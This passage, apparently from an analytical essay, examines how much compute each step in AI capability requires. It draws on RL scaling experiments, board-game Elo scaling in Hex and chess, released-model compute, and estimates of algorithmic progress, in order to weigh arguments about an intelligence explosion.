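A much larger controlled study gives a different picture of RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 similar problems held back from training, and fitted the formula

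share of the attainable gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

The attainable gain is the difference between the model's starting score and the ceiling it would reach with unlimited RL compute. M is the compute needed to achieve half of that gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best method, B was about 2, so going from 20 to 80 per cent of the attainable gain takes 16^(1/B), or about 4, times as much compute. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

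The multiple of 4 is not directly comparable with Ord's 10,000 because the two are for different gains. The ceiling in the main experiment was a score of 61 per cent, so if a model had started at 30 per cent, the fourfold increase would have raised its score from about 36 to 55. Khatri and colleagues also left the earliest and least predictable stage of training out of their fits, while OpenAI's charts cover several orders of magnitude. Near the ceiling, the compute needed for a further gain rises without limit, and the model cannot pass the ceiling with the same method and data, however much RL compute is used.

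Other changes can raise the ceiling. While developing their method, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 per cent by doing one part of the calculation with more precise numbers. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller one had used. The steep returns thus apply to training a given model with RL, and when those returns run out, someone has to pay for a better model.

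Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models solved a problem on the first attempt with how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. After RL, models most often did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. There were exceptions on tasks that the original model hardly ever managed. On a planning task called BoxNet, one model's first-attempt score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and its score over 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. A higher score after RL may therefore mean that the model can solve more problems, or only that it needs fewer attempts.

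The most favourable result comes from measuring progress by the number of steps in an argument. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned by RL to solve logic problems that needed more and more steps. The compute required rose as a power of the number of steps, and an exponential curve fitted worse in every setting. The exponent was 1.05 for the simplest kind of logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the number of steps took between 2 and 6 times the compute. Each added step therefore raises the compute required by a smaller percentage than the one before. With an exponent of 2.60, going from 10 steps to 11 takes 28 per cent more compute, and going from 20 to 21 takes 14 per cent more.

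These problems were artificial and had clear right answers, while real projects also require judgement about what to do next. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that equal steps in ability always require exponentially more compute. Reasoning depth is also closer to METR's time horizon than a percentage score is.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A developer pays for RL training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord compared an Anthropic reasoning model with the model it was probably built on. RL improved the score somewhat at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long. A 30-fold increase in the cost of each answer is a serious expense for a company that uses more compute to run models than to train them.

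Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent often takes 100 times as much compute, but not always. Ord found similar slopes for several models on AIME and the ARC-AGI reasoning test, but some models improved more slowly on some tests or stopped below 80 per cent. Ord also argues that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. This distinction matters less if the extra time produces something lasting, such as a better training method, because later models can use it without repeating the work.

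The compute multiples from all these experiments range from about 2 to a million, mainly because the gains are so different.

| Use of compute | Gain | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, Kaplan and colleagues | Half the total loss | 1,000,000 |
| Pre-training, Hoffmann and colleagues, with corrections | Half the avoidable loss | 50 to 90 |
| RL, OpenAI's o1 and o3 | AIME score from 20% to 80% | 10,000 |
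| RL, Khatri and colleagues | From 20% to 80% of the attainable gain | 4 |
| RL, logic problems | Twice as many reasoning steps | 2 to 6 |
| Longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 | AIME score from 20% to 80% | 100 |

None of these multiples is the cost ratio for intelligence in general.

### Will cheap models catch up?

If returns to compute diminish this steeply, a company that far outspends its rivals might gain little from it. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models* that cheap models will therefore converge in performance with the best ones. In their main calculation, two developers each start with a $1,000 training budget. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. One developer never raises its budget, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The other multiplies its budget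 by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

They assume that avoidable loss equals 1,070 × C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute. Working through their formula gives the following results.

| Years | Leader's advantage in compute | Avoidable loss, cheap model | Avoidable loss, leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
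| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. The calculation is correct, but the models converge because the gap is measured by subtracting one loss from the other. The ratio of their avoidable losses keeps growing, from 2 at the peak of the gap to 7 after ten years and about 50 after twenty. The time lag also grows. After ten years the cheap model matches the leading model of about five years earlier, and after twenty years it matches the leading model of nearly ten years earlier. If ability rises with the log of effective compute, as in Altman's rule, the cheap model falls further behind every year.

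Gundlach and colleagues judge the size of a gap in loss by calculating how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 13 tokens at the gap's peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. So an ideal observer could tell the two models apart from a couple of paragraphs even when they have supposedly converged. A human reader would need far more text. The difference might not matter for many everyday uses, but it could matter a great deal in a contest, or in research where a single error ruins the result.

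Their model also assumes that everyone gets each algorithmic improvement at the same time, and that the rate of improvement never changes. A company that keeps its methods secret would hold a larger lead. If better models speed up AI research, the company with the best models could also improve its algorithms faster than everyone else. The argument assumes no such speedup, so it cannot count as evidence against a fast takeoff.

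Gundlach and colleagues also assume that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. They acknowledge that RL and AI-generated data might violate this assumption, since a model can then learn things that the text does not contain. Most of the recent growth in training methods has been in RL and AI-generated data.

The paper's real-world evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run, the best quickly closed much of the gap with the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But scores on any exam must converge once the leaders approach full marks. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap stayed the same or grew. The data therefore support the claim that a given level of ability soon becomes cheap to use, but give little support to the claim that a small training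 budget will soon produce a model close to the best.

### Fixed methods and a limited range

Scaling experiments can isolate the effect of compute because the researchers hold everything else constant. For the same reason, the experiments can't show what compute will achieve once methods change. *The Scaling Paradox* treats algorithmic progress as reducing the compute needed for every level of intelligence by the same factor, which would leave the ratio of compute between levels unchanged.

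Some improvements in training method reduce the factor by which compute must grow to halve the avoidable loss, but others leave it unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing data only as the 0.27 power of compute. According to the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a developer who followed that advice to large enough scales would eventually need about 1,100 times the compute for each halving, compared with about 49 times if model size and data grew equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The saving from this change therefore depends on scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates it as a function of compute instead of as a single multiple.

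The order of training problems can have a similar effect. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, doubling the depth of reasoning took about 5 times the compute when models trained only on difficult problems, and about 2.5 times when they started with easy problems and worked up. Researchers chose these methods in advance, and no experiment of this kind lets a trained model look for a better method.

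The experiments are also limited in range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data because different experiments can give different slopes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found estimates from small models unreliable and hard to reproduce.

Extrapolation does sometimes work. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used training runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Chinchilla took almost 200 times as much, and it beat Gopher as they had predicted. But small errors in a formula can grow with distance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 training runs and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was accurate for balanced models but missed the loss by several per cent when a model was very large for its data or very small for it.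 They traced the errors to the assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently. Their own formula adds one exponent that lets the two interact:

loss = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^k

If k is 1, this formula is the same as that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Both formulas were tested on the largest models in a second set of runs, which had not been used to fit either one. The new formula had an average error of 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the original. At the scale of the leading companies' models, the two formulas give best ratios of data to model size that differ by a factor of 100.

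The largest of the 404 runs used about 4 × 10²¹ operations. *The Scaling Paradox* gives a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly 5,000 times as many. There is even less evidence for RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found few earlier studies, and Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of their predictions varied with the training problems and the subject tested.

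## Board games: the cost of a fixed step in playing strength

Board games give a cleaner test of the log rule than language does. Every game has a result, so a step in ability can be defined as a fixed change in the odds of winning, which corresponds to a fixed difference in Elo. Researchers can vary compute by enlarging a program's neural network, training it for longer or letting it search more positions before each move. In small games they also know what perfect play is, so they can tell when a program can no longer improve.

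Most of the controlled experiments use AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind introduced in 2017. A neural network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores what might follow those moves, and often finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the game's result, and the improved network guides the next round of searches. The program learns entirely from games against itself.

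### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because changing the board size adjusts the difficulty of the problem. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The models played hundreds of millions of games against each other. The best also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and Jones set MoHex's rating at zero.

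On each board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stays flat at first, because the smallest models play no better than random. It then rises linearly with the log of compute and flattens again at perfect play. The slope of the rise is the same on every board, about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. There are no sudden jumps in rating that might indicate a key insight.

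A larger board moves the whole line to the right. Jones's fitted equation for the sloping part is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Perfect play means an Elo of zero, so each one-step increase in board size raises the base-10 log of the compute needed by 430 ÷ 510, or 0.84, which is a factor of 7. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes about 120,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. The number of ways to arrange tokens grows far faster, by a factor of about 129 million between 8×8 and 9×9, so the learning method avoids nearly all of the extra work that an exhaustive search would require.

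Two other figures in Jones's text do not match the fitted equations. Jones states that with each increase in board size, the compute needed to do better than random play rises fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo. The published parameters of the equations give about twofold and 270 Elo.

Jones also measured how training compute trades against run-time compute on the 9×9 board. A model trained with 10 times the compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This held until the search was down to a single position. A developer who expects to play many games of Hex should therefore use a lot of compute for training. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 10 times the reinforcement learning compute improved performance only as much as about 3 times the run-time compute.

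### Other games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They varied the network's width from 4 to 256 neurons, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. Elo again rose in a straight line with the log of compute until play was nearly perfect. In both games, strength rose as the 0.55 power of compute, which is 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the gain in Hex.

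Neumann and Gros do not know why the slopes differ. The difference may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider. Neumann and Gros also left most of the training settings untuned, and they expect that tuning could change the exponents.

These slopes can be compared with that of a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with ten times the compute wins with odds of 10 to 1, a gain of exactly 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure as a reference line for language-model agents on open-ended tasks, where a steeper slope means that extra compute does more than add independent attempts. The slope for Hex is steeper than the reference line, and those for Connect Four and Pentago are much shallower. Jones noticed that a player with twice the compute seemed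 to win about two-thirds of the time, as in the random-number game, but the measured slope for Hex implies about 70 per cent.

The pattern also holds in single-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* compared programs in Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game, by giving each pair the same levels and counting the higher score as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend held when extrapolated to as much as 100 times the compute. The average game score could not be extrapolated this way.

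The table converts these slopes into the factor by which compute must increase to gain 200 Elo. A lead of 200 Elo gives the stronger player a 76 per cent chance of winning. The last two rows come from the historical records of Thompson and colleagues rather than from experiments.

| Game | Elo per tenfold increase | Cost ratio for 200 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 2.5 |
| Random-number game | 400 | 3.2 |
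| Starpilot | 241 | 6.8 |
| Craftax | 224 | 7.8 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 8.1 |
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 242 | 6.7 |
| Go, since 1990 | 246 | 6.5 |

Ratings can also depart from the straight line long before play is perfect. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero's rating in checkers and in Oware, an African seed-capturing game, rose steadily with network size and then fell. They ruled out a ceiling on playing strength as the cause in Oware, because programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. Both games usually end with an almost empty board, so the same few endings recur often in the training data. The largest Oware networks got better at these easy endings but worse at the opening.

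### Chess engines

Chess programs have improved for more than sixty years through faster computers and better software. In Thompson and colleagues' data, playing strength rises by 242 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 73 per doubling. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. One straight line fits the record from novice play to far above any human. This is evidence, at least in chess, against Good's guess that the compute needed for further progress falls sharply around the human level.

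Computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings, but some of that reflects better software from the same years.

To separate hardware gains from software gains, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading free chess program. A good desktop processor became about 8 times faster over those years, but the old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. Hardware supplied three doublings of effective compute and software supplied five. The eightfold speedup closed 30 to 50 per cent of the Elo gap between the versions, and software accounted for the rest. The range is wide because the gap was 631 points when Stockfish versions played each other and 379 in a list that included other programs. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

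Over a longer period, the software gains are large. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, whereas Deep Blue used 480 specialised chips. An earlier survey, summarised in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, estimated that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware in several fields, including chess and Go.

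### Do the gains shrink at the top?

The Elo gained from each doubling of search shrinks as chess programs search more. Houdini 3, a strong program from 2013, gained 303 Elo when testers doubled its search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 when they doubled it from 2 million to 4 million. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found the same pattern with an AlphaZero-style program trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

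| Searches per move | Elo | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Braun's network stayed the same throughout, so these figures show the returns to thinking longer, not to training a better player.

Part of the shrinkage comes from draws. Two very strong chess programs draw most of their games from a balanced position, which pulls their ratings together even if one of them almost never loses. The Stockfish developers publish match results on a wiki page, *Useful data*, that can be used to estimate this effect. They also use a second measure, which scores games in pairs. The two programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the measure compares the number of pairs a program wins with the number it loses, ignoring tied pairs. The table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained from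 8 times as much thinking time.

| Starting time per player | Openings | Gain in Elo | Gain on the pair measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 183 | 202 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 118 | 171 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 123 | 193 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 64 | 157 |

The two measures have different units, so only the changes within a column are comparable. Moving from fast games to slow ones cuts the Elo gain by 36 to 48 per cent, but the gain on the pair measure by only 15 to 19 per cent. Returns diminish on both measures, but most of the apparent decline in Elo gains comes from how Elo handles draws.

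### Better software can lower the ratio

The same tests give evidence on whether algorithmic progress changes the ratio of compute needed between levels or only reduces the compute needed at every level. In fast games, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times the thinking time of Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In slow games it needs about 16 times, though the developers extrapolated this figure from tests that stopped at 8 times.

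Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds matches Stockfish 14 with 60, and Stockfish 17 with 60 seconds matches Stockfish 14 with about 960. Moving from the lower strength to the higher takes the new version 6 times as much time and the old version about 16 times as much. About three years of software development reduced the thinking time needed at both levels and also the ratio between the two times.

This may be because each additional move a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine. With 10 possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Better software ignores more of the possible moves, which lowers the multiple for each additional move. Stockfish 10 examines about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 20, 21 times as many at 30 and 338 times as many at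 49. Newer versions skip more lines, so equal depth doesn't guarantee equal quality, but the match results show that the saving is real.

Software gains have continued. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 added a further 44. A new network design described in *Chessformer* (2026) added more than 100 Elo to Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, with a network of about the same size.

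### Whether this carries over

Within a game, each fixed gain in strength requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor, until play nears perfection. Moving to a harder game also multiplies the compute needed for a given standard of play. Progress in AI could require both increases in compute, because a system that does research has to get better at problems of a given difficulty, and the problems may also get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In Hex, achieving perfect play on a board one size larger each year requires 7 times as much effective compute as the year before.

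The best argument for applying the log law outside games is that it appears in games of connection, capture and survival, with one player or two, and with several learning methods. Mathematics and programming also share some features that make games easy to learn. Proof checkers and software tests can judge answers automatically, and a system can generate new problems to practise on.

Other kinds of work lack these features, which could raise or lower the compute needed for each step. Open-ended work has no known ceiling, so its gains may not flatten as they do for chess programs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that strength may be unbounded even in some games, depending on the rules and on whether draws are possible. But a researcher may wait weeks for one ambiguous result, whereas AlphaZero can quickly play millions of games under exact rules. Without a reliable score, extra search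 can also settle on an answer that only looks good. Games therefore support the log law as a reasonable expectation for checkable problems, but the ratios in the table already differ by a factor of three and can't be used to estimate the ratio for AI research.

AlphaZero is also a limited case of self-improvement, because a better player produces better training games, which in turn make the player better. Its Elo rating still rose only with the log of compute, so this loop did not cause runaway improvement. But the learning method stayed fixed, and a loop in which AI improves the method could behave differently.

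People still do much of the work of improving chess engines, and testing the changes takes a great deal of compute. According to *Chessformer*, the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test over 10,000 possible improvements a year, and 14 months of this work produced about 46 Elo. The Stockfish developers say that measuring differences accurately at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games, so the search for better methods takes more compute as the remaining improvements get smaller.

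## Released models: what each generation cost and how fast the price falls

Released AI models are messier evidence than game programs or controlled experiments, but they cover a far wider range of abilities, and a takeoff would involve their successors.

OpenAI's GPT series has the longest record. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times as large as the one before. A GPT-5 on the same trend would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, a million times as many as GPT-2. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts GPT-4.5, an intermediate step, at about 10 times GPT-4, while the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 15 to 30 times.

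| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of the previous model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 10²¹ | | Time horizon of 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10²³ | 100 | No ECI score |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 to 200 | ECI 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 10 to 30 | ECI 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Below 1 | ECI 150 |
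| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Unpublished | Unknown | ECI 174 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 ECI points higher than GPT-4 and used at least ten times the compute. GPT-5 scored another 12 points higher while using less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's methods improved at every step, so neither comparison gives a cost ratio in the sense used here.

The run of ever larger models ended in 2025 because OpenAI found a way to improve them with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which follows pre-training and includes reinforcement learning, and applied it to a smaller model. Scaling up reinforcement learning still took little compute then. The results were already visible when GPT-4.5 came out, since Epoch AI scores o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier, 5 points higher than GPT-4.5.

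Larger pre-training runs still made models better, but other improvements gave larger gains for the same money. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with compute when methods barely change, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores that this trend predicted for ten times the compute of GPT-4.

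Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their latest training runs are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year rests on little public data about post-training, where much of the recent growth has been. Even for GPT-4.5, one published estimate is about ten times as high as the others.

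### How much of the progress came from compute

That high estimate matters for the largest study of the question. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training compute, its release period and its developer:

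ln(odds of a correct answer) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect represents methods the whole field shares, the developer effect represents a company's own techniques, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 80 per cent, a 16-fold rise in the odds, would take more than 3,000 times the compute if methods did not change.

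Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and the peculiarities of individual models explained nearly half. But Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute, because compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of their last. By their formula, the extra compute should have raised the log of the odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5.

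This last result depends heavily on GPT-4.5. The study used an estimate of its compute from the website LifeArchitect.ai, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. With the range in the table above instead, and the same slope, compute would account for about 75 to 90 per cent of the gain. When Mertens and colleagues left out all the models with LifeArchitect estimates, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. The 5,000-fold increase also overstates how much compute the leading companies added over the period, because it starts from Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 had appeared four months earlier and scores about 13 points higher on the ECI.

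The study also gives some evidence that returns shrink as models grow. Ten times the compute tripled the odds of a correct answer among the major developers' smaller models, but multiplied the odds by only 1.6 among their larger ones. Measured this way, equal improvements in the odds take larger and larger multiples of compute. Some of the drop may come from errors in the compute estimates, which make the measured gain smaller and are worst for the largest models.

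A more basic problem is that compute and research effort rose together. The companies with the most compute also tended to have the most researchers and the most money for data. If better data improved their largest models in ways that the period and developer effects miss, the formula attributes that improvement to compute. The study also leaves out reasoning models, so we can learn little from it about the methods behind most progress since 2024.

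Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, faced the same difficulty with METR's time horizon. OpenAI's total research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, and at nearly the same rate. To separate compute from methods, they looked within two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. In both families, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute:

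time horizon = constant × (effective compute)^0.454

Doubling the time horizon therefore takes 2^(1/0.454), or about 4.6, times as much effective compute. This ratio is the same for every doubling if the power law holds, and the power law held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude. The trend showed signs of flattening slightly at the top, which would mean that the ratio rises. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizons for one of them, Qwen, from other benchmarks.

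This exponent lets us divide the historical growth in time horizons between training compute and better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this work's figure of 46 per cent for the share due to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues, however, assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so in their model halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's spending projections, which slow after about 2028, a time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

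They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. The assumption can't be tested against the historical record, because OpenAI's compute, staff and algorithms all grew over the same years. When they let researchers contribute as well, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but that calculation does not include AI systems doing the research.

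### How to measure the falling price

Each new level of ability has needed more compute than the last, but the compute needed to reach any given level has fallen quickly. Researchers estimate how quickly by comparing models of similar ability from different years. If no two models match in ability, they also need to know how much ability rises with compute when methods stay the same.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on the ECI. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 2.3 years later, in July 2025, and Epoch AI scores it at 141. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts Kimi K2's training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of GPT-4's. Even if Kimi K2 had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed for that level would have fallen 2.3-fold a year.

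But Kimi K2 also scores 14 points higher, and gaining those points with the old methods would have taken extra compute. The Llama 3.1 family gives a rough idea of how much. Meta trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on the same text as its smallest, with 8 billion, so the largest took about 50 times the compute. It scores 13.6 points higher, or 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 14 points takes about 60 times the compute. A developer using the methods of 2023 would then have needed about 420 times as much compute as Moonshot to build a model as good as Kimi K2, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

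The estimate of how fast algorithms improved depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth. It is about 6-fold a year if the tenfold increase is worth 15 points, and about 39-fold a year if it is worth 5.

Published estimates vary just as widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the best-known early one. According to Tadepalli's summary, it used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, has since explained in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it has a serious weakness, because its statistical model assumed that every company had equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true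 growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two similar ones, which have halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The three estimates are of different quantities, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. The 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that progress is about fourfold a year. The 7½-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks what customers pay to run models. It found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms.

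Higher estimates come from newer models and broader tests. For each level of a benchmark index, the post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes gives the title's figure of 60-fold a year, while the median is about 16-fold.

The table includes these estimates and the two newest, from February and October 2026. Several of the figures and ranges come from Epoch AI's survey. Mertens and colleagues estimate a 7.5-fold gain between periods about 1.6 years apart, which the table shows as a yearly rate.

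| Source | What falls in price | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model, without hardware gains | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for an MMLU-Pro score | 3.4-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a time horizon | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
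| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a level on an index like the ECI | 6-fold (2 to 50), or 10- to 20-fold by other methods |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress* | Least training compute for a level on a benchmark index | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training compute, a best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Average of four estimates, mainly the cost of running a model | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

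The 7.5-fold gain in Mertens and colleagues' data is also somewhat suspect. All of it came between the first and second periods, even though the field kept advancing between the second and third. Among the major developers alone, the gain over the whole window was only about twofold and was not statistically significant.

### Improvements that need scale

Even a threefold yearly gain is hard to trace to particular inventions. The estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* amount to a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to reproduce this by training small models with individual improvements added or removed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate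 gains would predict 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with further innovations from other studies, the total for small models is below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only when models are large. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, has a larger advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, as compute grows. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one fairly high level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives a total improvement of 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended account for 88 per cent of that improvement, measured in orders of magnitude.

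Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement scale-independent if it saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Such an improvement doesn't change how many times more compute each step up in intelligence takes. The switch to transformers lowered that ratio, and newer versions of Stockfish lower it in chess. The changes to transformers since 2017 that the experiments covered had almost no effect on it.

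The experiments used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM runs fewer than 10¹⁷, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers at least five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in slope in the historical data and judged them negligible. Neither result is conclusive, because the historical data are too noisy to show a modest change in slope and the experiments are too small to show that the change continues at larger scales.

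If large gains do need scale, hardware could limit how far better algorithms alone can take AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T alone gives 20,000, and doubling both gives 40,000. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms and see no benefit until someone built more hardware.

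The same paper offers a less restrictive explanation of the history. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because their companies were building ever larger models. With a fixed stock of hardware, they might have looked for different improvements and found them. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, because compute never stopped growing.

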